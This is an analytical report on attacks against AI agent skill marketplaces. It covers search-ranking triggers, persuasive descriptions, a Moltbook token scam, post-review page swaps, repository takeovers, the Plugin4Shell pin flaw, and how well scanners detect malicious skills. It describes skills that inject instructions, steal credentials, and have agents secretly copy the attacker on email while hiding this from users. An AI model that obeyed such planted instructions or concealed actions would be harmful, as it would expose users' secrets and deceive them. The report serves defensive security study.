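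| Trigger added to the skill | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average by arithmetic) | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Made for another model, from its scores alone | 14–18% | 24–27% | about 50% |
| Made for another model, with access to its internals | 23–24% | 24–28% | 60–62% |
| Made for the OpenAI model, from its scores alone | 56% | 65% | 80% |

Half of the unaltered skills would also reach the top ten, so the 80% figure is less impressive than the rise from 15% to 56% in the top three. Triggers built using only another model's scores had almost no effect on rank when transferred, although Saha and colleagues call these transfer results meaningful. A marketplace could therefore make the attack harder by hiding its search scores, though attackers could still learn something from the order of the results.

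ClawHub's search also considers matching words and popularity. The researchers modelled its score for skill *s* and query *q* as

*S*(*s*, *q*) = *S*_lex(*s*, *q*) + *S*_vec(*s*, *q*) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads(*s*)),

where *S*_lex measures matching words and *S*_vec measures the similarity of the embeddings. They gave each altered skill 579 downloads, the average in a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, and it beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. In a harder test, based on the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, the attacker started with no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, which suggests that even a few early downloads matter.

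Under this formula, an attacker could get much of the advantage of a popular skill with a few hundred fake downloads. If the logarithm is natural, the first 579 downloads add about 0.51 to the score, and raising the total tenfold adds only another 0.18.

The second test measured which skill an agent chooses from the search results. The researchers made four copies of each skill and added one sentence to each copy's description: an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to use it, a claim that it was actively maintained, or a claim that it was trustworthy. They then gave an agent a task that suited the skill and had it choose between the original and one of the copies, which worked identically. With five tasks per skill, this made 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

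The agents chose the copy in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. All four models chose the copies more than half the time, and Gemma and Qwen did so more than 80% of the time. Exaggeration and direct instructions worked best. These choices are understandable, since the copy's description promised more and the agent had no evidence that the promise was false.

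The rate on a real marketplace could be quite different. A search usually returns more than two skills, and an agent may also see the publisher or the number of downloads. The two OpenAI models date from 2025, so newer models may choose differently. The researchers tested discovery and selection separately, so the results don't show how often a skill would succeed at both.

### A skill promoted to agents on Moltbook

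On Moltbook, attackers can advertise skills to agents that aren't looking for one. Agents that have joined return to the site without a new request from their users. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that their recurring task is to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. This exposes them to prompt injection in strangers' posts.

During an audit of ClawHub, Straiker found an attacker whose account, BobVonNeumann, posed as an AI agent on Moltbook and promoted a skill called bob-p2p-beta to other agents. The attacker had published the skill on ClawHub under the name 26medias. SecurityWeek reports that Straiker judged 71 of the 3,505 skills in the audit malicious and another 73 high-risk.

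The skill's operator presented it as a decentralised marketplace for APIs. According to Somalkar and Regalado, it instructed agents to store the private key of the user's Solana wallet in plain text, buy a worthless token called $BOB and send all payments through the operator's servers. One of the two servers was offline and the other listed no APIs, so the marketplace had nothing to sell. The operator also published runware, an image-generation skill. Straiker suspects it was meant to make the operator look legitimate, but also flags it as potentially malicious.

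According to blockchain records, the wallet that created $BOB had funded the payment servers' wallet with 0.25 SOL, and Straiker concludes that the same operator controls both. Straiker dates the token to 1 December 2024, about a year before OpenClaw appeared. If that date is right, the operator already had a token to sell and later used agents to find buyers.

The harm is less clear. Straiker describes the case as private key theft, but in the behaviour it documents, the skill leaves the key readable on the user's disk, where other malware could find it, and doesn't send it to the operator. The total market value of $BOB was only about $2,400, and Straiker doesn't report how many agents installed the skill or how many did so because of Moltbook. Straiker says attackers already exploit this route widely, but it documents only this campaign in detail.

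Other Moltbook posts promote untrusted skills. *No Agent's Land*, a self-published study, classed 18.28% of the posts it analysed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. This broad category includes attempts to steal credentials and to make agents run commands, so the share that promotes skills must be smaller. A user can reduce the risk by requiring approval before an agent on Moltbook installs anything.

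## How an approved skill can turn malicious later

A user can choose the genuine skill, see clean scan results and still run malicious code later. A review covers one version at one moment, but the agent runs whatever is there when the user makes a request. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, someone swaps a file in the instant between a program checking it and opening it, but with skills the gap can last for months.

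Suppose someone reviews a weather skill and a user then installs it. A month later the publisher changes the skill, and the user's agent installs the update automatically, though the reviewer saw only the original files. Each time the user asks about rain, the agent reads the updated files and contacts the addresses in them.

| Event | What the user assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
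| Review | The reviewer checked everything that matters | The skill depends on a web page or server that someone else can change |
| Installation | The installer fetches the files that the reviewer saw | The repository has a new owner, or its owner has replaced the files |
| Update | The new version is as safe as the old one | The same changes reach people who first installed a clean copy. With the Plugin4Shell flaw, they could do so even when the marketplace had fixed the version |
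| Execution | Linked pages still say what they said at review | The page's owner has rewritten it, as the security company AIR did in a demonstration |

The risk at installation depends partly on where a marketplace keeps its files. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared three marketplaces in *Context Matters*. ClawHub stores and distributes its own copies of skills. The command-line tools of skills.sh and SkillsDirectory download skills from GitHub, so a repository's owner can change a listed skill without submitting anything to the marketplace. The researchers also found 21,800 skills that were still in marketplace indexes but no longer in the linked repositories.

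### A linked page that changed after review

In June 2026, AIR, which later discovered the TrojanPony campaign, published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill's stated purpose was to build a promotional web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Because GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, the new skill immediately appeared to have 36,000. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

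The skill told the agent to install Stitch's developer kit by following documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those on skills.sh, rated the skill safe because they examine only the files in the package, not the pages those files link to. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. The skill folder never changed, so users had no update to notice.

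Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the experiment on GitHub and found the skill file still in the marketplace repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report, with its links to the look-alike address. The file contains no malicious code. Its setup steps present the linked documentation as authoritative and instruct the agent to install whatever is missing and not to trouble the user with technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same steps for a new tool that changes often. Only the address is wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

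Hoppe's inspection confirms how the attack was set up, but not how many agents it reached. AIR is the only source for the claims that it reached roughly 26,000 agents, that some were on corporate accounts, and that AIR could have taken full control of all of them. The Hacker News advises scepticism about all three, noting that AIR used the same write-up to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching.

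AIR counted agents by the email addresses that the script sent back. If the figure is accurate, it is stronger evidence than an install count, because each agent must have followed the instructions on the rewritten page. In *Plugin4Shell*, a report on a later flaw, AIR says it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". AIR's script only collected an address, so this describes what a more harmful script could have done.

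The surviving file is still a risk because whoever controls the look-alike address decides what an agent with this skill reads during setup. AIR controlled the address during the experiment, but domain registrations expire, and a later owner could put anything there.

Criminals use the same method. The Hacker News reports that for months they have kept the submitted skill clean and put the payload on a site that the agent visits only at installation. The content that changes doesn't have to be code. For example, the money-radar skill fetched product recommendations from its publisher's server each time it ran. Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason.

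### Repositories that change hands

A GitHub repository's address includes the name of the account that owns it. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but someone else may be able to register the old account name. If that person also creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops working and old links lead to their files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, but less popular ones remain open to takeover.

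A marketplace that still lists the old address will then deliver the new owner's files under the original skill's name and reputation. A copy already on a user's disk doesn't change until the agent updates it.

Holzbauer and colleagues looked for such openings in a collection of 238,180 distinct skills. They registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, but did not create any repositories, so the old redirects kept working. They still hold the account names so that nobody else can take them.

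The researchers found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over, which together held 121 skills. Skills.sh listed 77 of these and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44. Most of the skills had few users. The median affected skill on skills.sh had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The number of vulnerable skills was probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. They reported the problem to both marketplaces and recommended that the marketplaces distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

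AIR gives much larger figures. By its count, repository takeovers compromised 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents, an average of about 145 agents per skill. That average is compatible with the academic study's median of 25 downloads, because a few popular skills can raise an average a great deal. AIR may have found more skills because it searched later or more widely, or because it included repositories with fewer than five stars.

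AIR is the only source for both of its figures, and its wording doesn't make clear whether criminals took over the repositories or AIR did so itself as a demonstration. The academic study is better evidence that the weakness exists, but it counts skills that could have been hijacked rather than actual hijackings. Attackers do take over repositories by other means, as the TrojanPony attacker did in breaking into 20 legitimate ones.

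### Clones that turned malicious after a week

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then change it. The security company Zenity found such a campaign in August 2026. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from the repository's history and archived copies of skills.sh.

On 2 July an attacker using the account karli-paperclip set up a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip's, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, and their files were still identical to the originals. The attacker added malicious code outside the skills on 6 July, then put a poisoned setup guide in seven places among them on 11 July. The listings kept their names and install counts throughout, so the malicious version kept the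 reputation of the clean one.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The guide was a separate document that the agent was supposed to open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so a reviewer who read only the main files would have missed it. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package. It also had the agent fetch and run an infostealer. On a Mac or Linux machine, the infostealer checked 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud logins, .env files, the settings of AI coding tools and other secrets.

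The same attacker published two packages on PyPI on 13 and 20 July. Defenders identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned malicious, and appeared on its trending list that July. One likely reason is that every change to a PyPI package requires a new upload, which scanners can examine, while the poisoned guide arrived as an ordinary edit to a GitHub repository that skills.sh already listed.

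Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The removals did not delete copies on users' machines or in other repositories. Zenity advises anyone whose machine ran the malware to treat the agent and the machine as compromised, and to replace every credential within reach if they cannot rule that out.

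### What an install count shows

By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. That total adds up the counts of several skills from the same repository, so one person can be counted many times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls the installs downloads in its headline, though the article explains that they are not unique users. Zenity says it does not know how many people the campaign harmed.

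In the published figures for 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills on the trending list had 46,600 between them, almost exactly six times as many. This would happen if most users installed all six together and the site counted each skill separately. The counts near 300,000 for several individual skills at the end of the campaign also fit this explanation. If so, the 1.7 million installs represent roughly 280,000 installations of the set. The number of people would be lower still, since one person may install the set on several machines, and automated systems that build and test software may reinstall it on every run.

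Many of those installations may not have led to theft. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean skill files, though a later update could have replaced them. After that date, the agent still had to open the guide and follow it, or the user had to trigger the malware some other way, such as by installing the attacker's version of Paperclip. Zenity watched the malware collect credentials in its own test environment, which proves that the malware worked but is little evidence of how often it succeeded elsewhere.

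Attackers can also inflate install counts. One of the cloned skills had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker's first known activity on GitHub. That is fast for an unknown publisher, though Zenity doesn't say whether the installs were genuine.

A count can also be too low. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, skills.sh receives data about skills from its command-line tool when the user has left usage reporting on. A user who switches reporting off, or copies a skill's folder straight from GitHub, probably isn't counted.

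An install count is therefore better evidence of how visible a skill was than of how many people it harmed. Visibility still matters because a place on the trending list brings in more users. Zenity also has an incentive to report large numbers. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that the company sells security for agents and used the report to promote a free tool for testing skills.

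### Pinning

The standard defence against later changes is pinning, which fixes an installation to one reviewed version. Git, the system GitHub and similar sites use to track changes, gives each saved state of a project, called a commit, a 40-character hash. A marketplace records the hash of the commit its reviewer read, and the agent installs only that commit. Any later change creates a new commit with its own hash, but users stay on the old one until someone reviews the change and updates the pin.

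The pin has to be a hash, because a repository's owner can point a name such as "main" or "latest" at new code at any time. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of automated build steps that refer to a repository's main branch, which run whatever that branch contains at the time.

Pinning works well against a repository takeover. The new owner cannot produce different files with the same hash, so a pinned installation either receives the reviewed files or fails, which is inconvenient but safe. To prevent such failures, Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep an unchangeable snapshot of every skill, which would remain available if the repository disappeared. ClawHub already keeps immutable version records. But these protect users only while they stay on a reviewed version, and anyone who always installs the newest version gets whatever the publisher released last.

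For the Paperclip clones, a pin to the files of 5 July would have kept the clean skills, but a pin made on 12 July would have kept the poisoned guide. Pinning does not improve the review, and if nobody reviewed the skill, it locks in an unknown version.

Pinning would not have stopped AIR's demonstration, because it does not cover text that the agent fetches at run time. The skill's own files never changed, so their hash stayed correct while the page they linked to became malicious. Red Hat makes the same point about plugins that connect to a remote MCP server. The plugin can pin the server's address, but the operator can change the server's replies without a commit or a review.

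An author can close part of this gap by copying the documentation into the skill folder, so that the hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, which is a drawback for a tool that changes every week. The Hacker News advises companies to review what a skill points to as well as what it contains, and to assume that any outside instruction the agent fetches will run with the agent's full access. Packages that a skill installs during setup need their own pins for the same reason.

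Pinning also delays security fixes. If a user has thirty pinned skills, someone has to read the changes to all thirty, and known flaws stay in place until that happens. Automatic updates deliver fixes sooner but skip the user's review. As a compromise, the marketplace can review each new version and then update the pin, so the agent automatically updates to code that someone has checked. This works only if the agent installs nothing but the pinned version.

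### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026 AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that the files they installed matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while it still reported the approved version. Gemini CLI did download the right commit, but a later step could put other files on the disk.

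*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line. Once the files are on disk, the agent must determine which commit they belong to, compare it with the pinned commit, and stop if the two differ. A hash offers no protection without this comparison. A signature over the whole folder could also reveal a swap, but only if the agent verified it against the installed files.

According to AIR, the fix has to be made in the agent, because the agent turns the pin into files. A marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub does not allow the trick that form uses. But this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help users of Gemini CLI.

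AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to do anything. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that this requires automatic updates to be on. Otherwise the swapped code arrives only when the user next installs or updates the plugin. The attacker also needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the author may turn dishonest, someone may steal a maintainer's account, or the repository may get a new owner. A pin is most useful in these situations, and the flaw removed its protection.

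AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" estimates how many agents had the flaw, not how many an attacker reached. Exposure was probably narrower than that suggests, because GitHub blocks the main form of the attack and hosts most of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected, though its share of plugins may differ. Holzbauer and colleagues had also described another supply-chain weakness, hijackable skill repositories, at a workshop in May, before AIR called Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem.

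AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The table shows the status on 27 September, when Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic released this version on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
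| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the program, which it is retiring for most users |

Users could easily have missed the news. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes but not the pin check. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, an identifier in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Many companies use these numbers to decide what to patch, so their software may not have flagged the old versions. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line program describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository, which conflicts with AIR's finding.

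Users of Claude Code and Codex should install the fixed versions or later ones. Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Anyone still using Gemini CLI or Copilot can turn off automatic plugin updates where the program allows it. This removes the zero-click route, but the next manual update still carries the risk. For all four agents, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins point to. Updating the agent may not change existing plugin files, so a user who suspects an earlier swap should delete the plugin and reinstall it using the fixed version of the agent.

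## Scanning skills for malicious behaviour

Pinning a skill to a reviewed version only helps if the review was sound. With tens of thousands of skills on a single marketplace, much of the reviewing is done by scanners, which are programs that check skills for signs of malicious behaviour. Scanners use four main methods, and many combine several. The weather skill that read API keys from the .env file and sent them away can illustrate all four.

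### Four ways to examine a skill

Pattern matching, the simplest method, searches a skill's files for text or bytes that often appear in malicious code. The scanner may use regular expressions, which describe text patterns, or YARA rules, which can require several patterns to occur together. Rufio's reported scan used YARA rules. A rule for the weather skill could look for a script that both mentions the .env file and makes a web request. This rule would also flag many legitimate skills, which read a key from .env and send it to the service that issued it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed rules for known targets with a clear signature, because rules are fast and give the same answer every time. However, they would miss an attack with unfamiliar wording.

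A scanner can also analyse a script's structure by parsing it into a tree of function calls and assignments. This lets it tell a command that the script runs from a comment that only mentions one. It can then mark the contents of .env as sensitive and follow them from variable to variable. This technique, called taint tracking, can follow the keys even when the weather skill mixes them into the forecast data. But this kind of analysis needs code, and only about a tenth of ClawHub's skills include code files. It also can't follow data into a program that the skill downloads later.

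A language model can read the instructions and judge whether each step suits the skill's stated purpose. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't require the user's API keys. The model can also flag a false prerequisite, which may consist only of ordinary sentences and a link. Its judgement is less consistent than a rule, and it may flag legitimate skills that install helper programs or ask for tokens. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since the file it is checking may contain instructions addressed to it, so Yang and colleagues have their scanner treat every file it audits as untrusted.

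The fourth method, which Chen and colleagues also used, is to run the skill in a sandbox with decoy credentials and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. A decoy in a request to an unknown server is direct evidence that the credential was sent, but not of the motive. A sandbox also misses code that doesn't run during the test, such as code that waits for a certain date or for a program the test machine lacks.

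None of the four methods could have foreseen the later change to the linked page in AIR's demonstration.

### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

Liu and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model, a sandbox and human review in a study first released in February 2026. They started with 25,187 skills from the index skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP.

| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
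|---|---|---|
| Collected in January 2026 | 98,380 | 100% |
| Flagged by patterns or the language model | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a suspicious sign when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

For the static stage, the researchers defined 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting credentials, sending data to outside servers and running downloaded scripts. They searched the code with regular expressions and had GPT-5.2 read each SKILL.md for hidden instructions and attempts to manipulate the agent.

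They then ran each of the 4,287 candidates in its own container, with decoy credentials and a 60-second limit, three to five times with different inputs. A skill went on to human review if it sent out a decoy credential, contacted an undocumented address, decoded hidden code or unexpectedly requested administrator rights. Two researchers independently compared the behaviour of all 762 flagged skills with their documentation. Most of the 605 they did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers and network security testers.

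Only 3.7% of the statically flagged skills turned out to be malicious, so static flags were useful mainly for choosing which skills to inspect further. The two indexes later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent support for their verdicts, but the operators were responding to a report that included the researchers' evidence.

The researchers divide most of the malicious skills into two groups. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code without trying to override the agent's other instructions, and they often collect credentials too. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" override the agent's instructions without running outside code. One makes the agent blind-copy the attacker on every email and tells it not to mention this to the user. Another bans the agent from using the tool for asking the user questions. Eight skills do both,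 and the remaining 23 fit neither description.

This division matters for scanning because a monitor that watches for downloaded code would catch the thieves but miss the hijackers. The division may not describe attackers in general, though, because one actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand. All 85 share 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the skill never transmits the user's credentials. Given the published counts, this actor must have produced at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. After finding one of the 85, a scanner that compared new skills with known malicious ones could have caught nearly all the others.

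Liu and colleagues labelled 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 skills, counting each instance of an attack technique separately. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in script files, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most of them.

SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of the 632 attack instances, but most of those weren't attempts to manipulate the agent through language. Such attempts account for 209 instances in total, so even if all of them were in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the instances there would be of other kinds, such as commands that download and run a script. The 85 brand imitations supplied 370 of the 632 instances, so the 84.2% figure depends heavily on one actor's template.

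One malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three lines added to a file of 484. The added lines told the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file to the attacker. A reader might miss them, but comparing the file with the original would reveal them immediately.

The 157 confirmed cases are a lower bound. To see what they had missed, the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the same rate holds for all 4,130, there were about 78 more, which would raise the total to about 235 and the share to 0.24%.

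Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues don't establish how many of these triggers would have done harm. If all of them were malicious, about 4% of skills would be malicious. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox. The true share for these two indexes in January 2026 was therefore higher than 0.16%, but the study can't show by how much.

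### Why estimates of prevalence differ so much

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills run from about 0.1% to about 20%. Much higher figures also circulate, but they measure other things. The best known, 26.1%, is the share of skills found to be vulnerable in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an earlier study of 42,447 skills. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* cites that study as the research behind its scanner. According to NVIDIA, the study also found likely malicious intent in 5.2% of skills.

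A vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, and an honest developer can easily create one. SkillSpector's list of vulnerability patterns includes failing to pin a package's version and describing a skill's trigger too broadly. Liu and colleagues write that the study behind the 26.1% figure could not distinguish malice from developers' mistakes or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran. The security company Snyk made that distinction in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). It found a critical security issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills but confirmed only 76 (1.9%) as malicious.

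Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET called about 25,000 skills suspicious, roughly eight times as many as it called malicious. Counts can therefore vary widely with the label, even within one company's data. The table lists only skills the researchers judged malicious. The percentages for Koi, Chen and colleagues, and Etteib and colleagues are calculated from their counts.

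| Source | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three marketplaces | 131 | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two indexes, January | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of 2026 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 drawn at random from SkillsMP, February | 83 | 0.49% |
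| Snyk, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984, early 2026 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February | 341 | 11.9% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different marketplaces. ClawHub accepted direct uploads and was the target of ClawHavoc, while SkillsMP and skills.rest index skills from GitHub. But estimates for the same marketplace differ too. Etteib and colleagues confirmed that 48 of 30,228 ClawHub skills were malicious, or 0.16%, while Koi's figure was 11.9%. The Etteib snapshot is about as large as ClawHub was in March, so it probably dates from after the first wave of removals. Etteib and colleagues also searched mainly for malicious instructions, not malicious code, and tuned their detector to minimise false alarms.

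A single campaign can account for most of the malicious skills in a small marketplace. Excluding the ClawHavoc campaign, the share of ClawHub skills that Koi found malicious falls from 11.9% to about 0.2%, close to the figures from much larger collections. By mid-February the share had dropped below 8% even with ClawHavoc included, because ClawHub had grown faster than Koi's count of malicious skills.

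This growth casts doubt on the highest estimate. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Cisco in March that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Eight hundred is 20% of 4,000, but ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills when Koi counted 824 malicious ones. The estimate probably divides a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

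The measured rate of malicious skills also depends on how thoroughly researchers test for them. On SkillsMP, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 of 73,193 skills (0.19%) as malicious in January, and Chen and colleagues found a rate of 0.49% in a random sample in February. The marketplace more than doubled in size between the two snapshots, but Chen and colleagues also tested each candidate for longer and under more conditions.

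Unit 42 used yet another measure, classifying problems by cause. It attributed 81.1% of them to developers' oversights, such as documentation errors, and 18.9% to adversarial intent. It also placed 2,490 skills, 5.0% of the registry, in its top risk tier because they contained multi-stage attack chains. That 5.0% isn't comparable with a count of skills that people have individually confirmed as malicious.

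These figures give every listing equal weight, however many users it has, so none of them measures the chance that a particular user will install a malicious skill.

### What an alarm means when malicious skills are rare

How far a user can trust a scanner's alarms depends on what share of skills are malicious. Suppose a marketplace checks 100,000 skills with a scanner that catches 99% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

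Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 skills, catching 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the good ones. If 0.16% of the skills are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' study, the scanner catches about 158 of the 160 malicious skills but also flags about 998 good ones. Only about 14% of the skills it flags are malicious.

If 12% are malicious, roughly what Koi found, there are 12,000 malicious skills. The scanner catches 11,880 of them and wrongly flags 880 good ones, so about 93% of its alarms are right. The scanner is the same in both cases, but good skills outnumber bad ones by about 7 to 1 in this marketplace and about 600 to 1 in the other.

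In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *r* the share of them that the scanner catches (its recall) and *f* the share of good skills that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the false-alarm rate *f* matters more than the recall *r*. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would leave the share of flagged skills that are malicious at about 14%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 61%. This is why Liu and colleagues ran a quick scan of every skill, then a slower test of the few thousand it flagged.

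### How detectors perform on MalSkillBench

The scanner in this example is better than any that researchers have measured on a broad test. Guo and colleagues built such a test, MalSkillBench, because the available malicious skills were too similar. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills are real, and these come from the researchers' ClawHub collection. Another 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners.

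A language model wrote the other 3,214 by adapting known attacks and embedding them in ordinary skills. The researchers covered 108 combinations of harmful behaviour, type of attack and hiding place. A coding agent ran each candidate in a sandbox, and the researchers kept it only if the expected behaviour appeared in the system's records or a second model detected it in the agent's answer. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks that relied on written instructions. Guo and colleagues also counted a written attack as a pass if the agent noticed and refused it, so agents obeyed fewer than 75.8% of these attacks.

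In a test of nine scanners in twelve configurations, the full version of Sentry's Skill Scanner, which adds a language model to fixed rules, caught the largest share of malicious skills. It caught 98.4% but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

VirusTotal's recall on the 703 real skills was 87.9%. Most of those skills deliver conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills whose main purpose was to steal credentials. VirusTotal would rank among the best scanners in a test limited to known attacks, but that test would show little about how it handles a skill like the weather tool.

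Most scanners found attacks in a skill's instructions harder to detect than attacks in its code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which relies on a language model, caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Guo and colleagues write in their summary that the strongest detector also collapses on prompt injection, but their detailed results contradict this. Sentry's full version caught 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, though false alarms are its weakness.

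Guo and colleagues tested two kinds of older security tools, five scanners made for software packages and six defences against prompt injection. Each tool either missed most malicious skills or flagged most benign ones. Combining one of each kind didn't help. If an alarm from either tool counted, false alarms increased, and if both had to agree, they usually missed the attack. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures to a shared limitation, that neither kind compares what the code does with the behaviour described in the instructions.

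### SkillLite and the role of purpose

This comparison is the central step in SkillLite, a detector developed by Ou and colleagues. SkillLite is designed for small language models that run on a user's own computer, so a company doesn't have to send private files to an outside service. Small models tend to miss a harmful step buried in a long skill, so SkillLite gives the model a prepared summary instead of the whole folder.

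Conventional analysers first scan every file for security-relevant actions, such as opening a key file or contacting a server. Separately, the model reads SKILL.md and lists the skill's goal and the abilities it should need. SkillLite then attaches the surrounding text or code to each action found, and the model decides whether the goal justifies the actions, individually and together. For the weather skill, the model would have to decide whether providing a forecast justifies access to the .env file.

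Removing the step that works out the skill's purpose reduced recall on another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, from 96.1% to 29.2%. The model still had the list of suspicious actions but, without the skill's purpose, it failed to flag most of them.

On MalSkillBench, SkillLite caught 86.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5.1% of benign ones, taking about 27 seconds per skill. On a second set, made up of 157 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study and 299 benign ones, it caught only 73.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the benign ones. AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3% of the same 157 but wrongly flagged 16.7% of the benign skills. The SkillLite team shares members with the teams that built MalSkillBench and the 157-skill collection, so a test by another group would be useful.

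The table applies the formula from the last example to error rates measured on MalSkillBench. The SkillLite and SkillSpector rows use measurements by Ou and colleagues, and the other rows use measurements by Guo and colleagues.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Good skills flagged | Alarms right at 0.16% prevalence | Alarms right at 12% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 97% |
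| SkillLite | 86.9% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 70% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% | 43% |
| Sentry, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 63.8% | 27.2% | 0.4% | 24% |

At the lower prevalence, fewer than one in thirty of SkillLite's alarms would be correct, and fewer than one in a hundred of Sentry's. VirusTotal would have the highest share of correct alarms, but with its recall on this benchmark, a clean verdict lowers the chance that a skill is malicious only from about 1 in 625 to 1 in 800.

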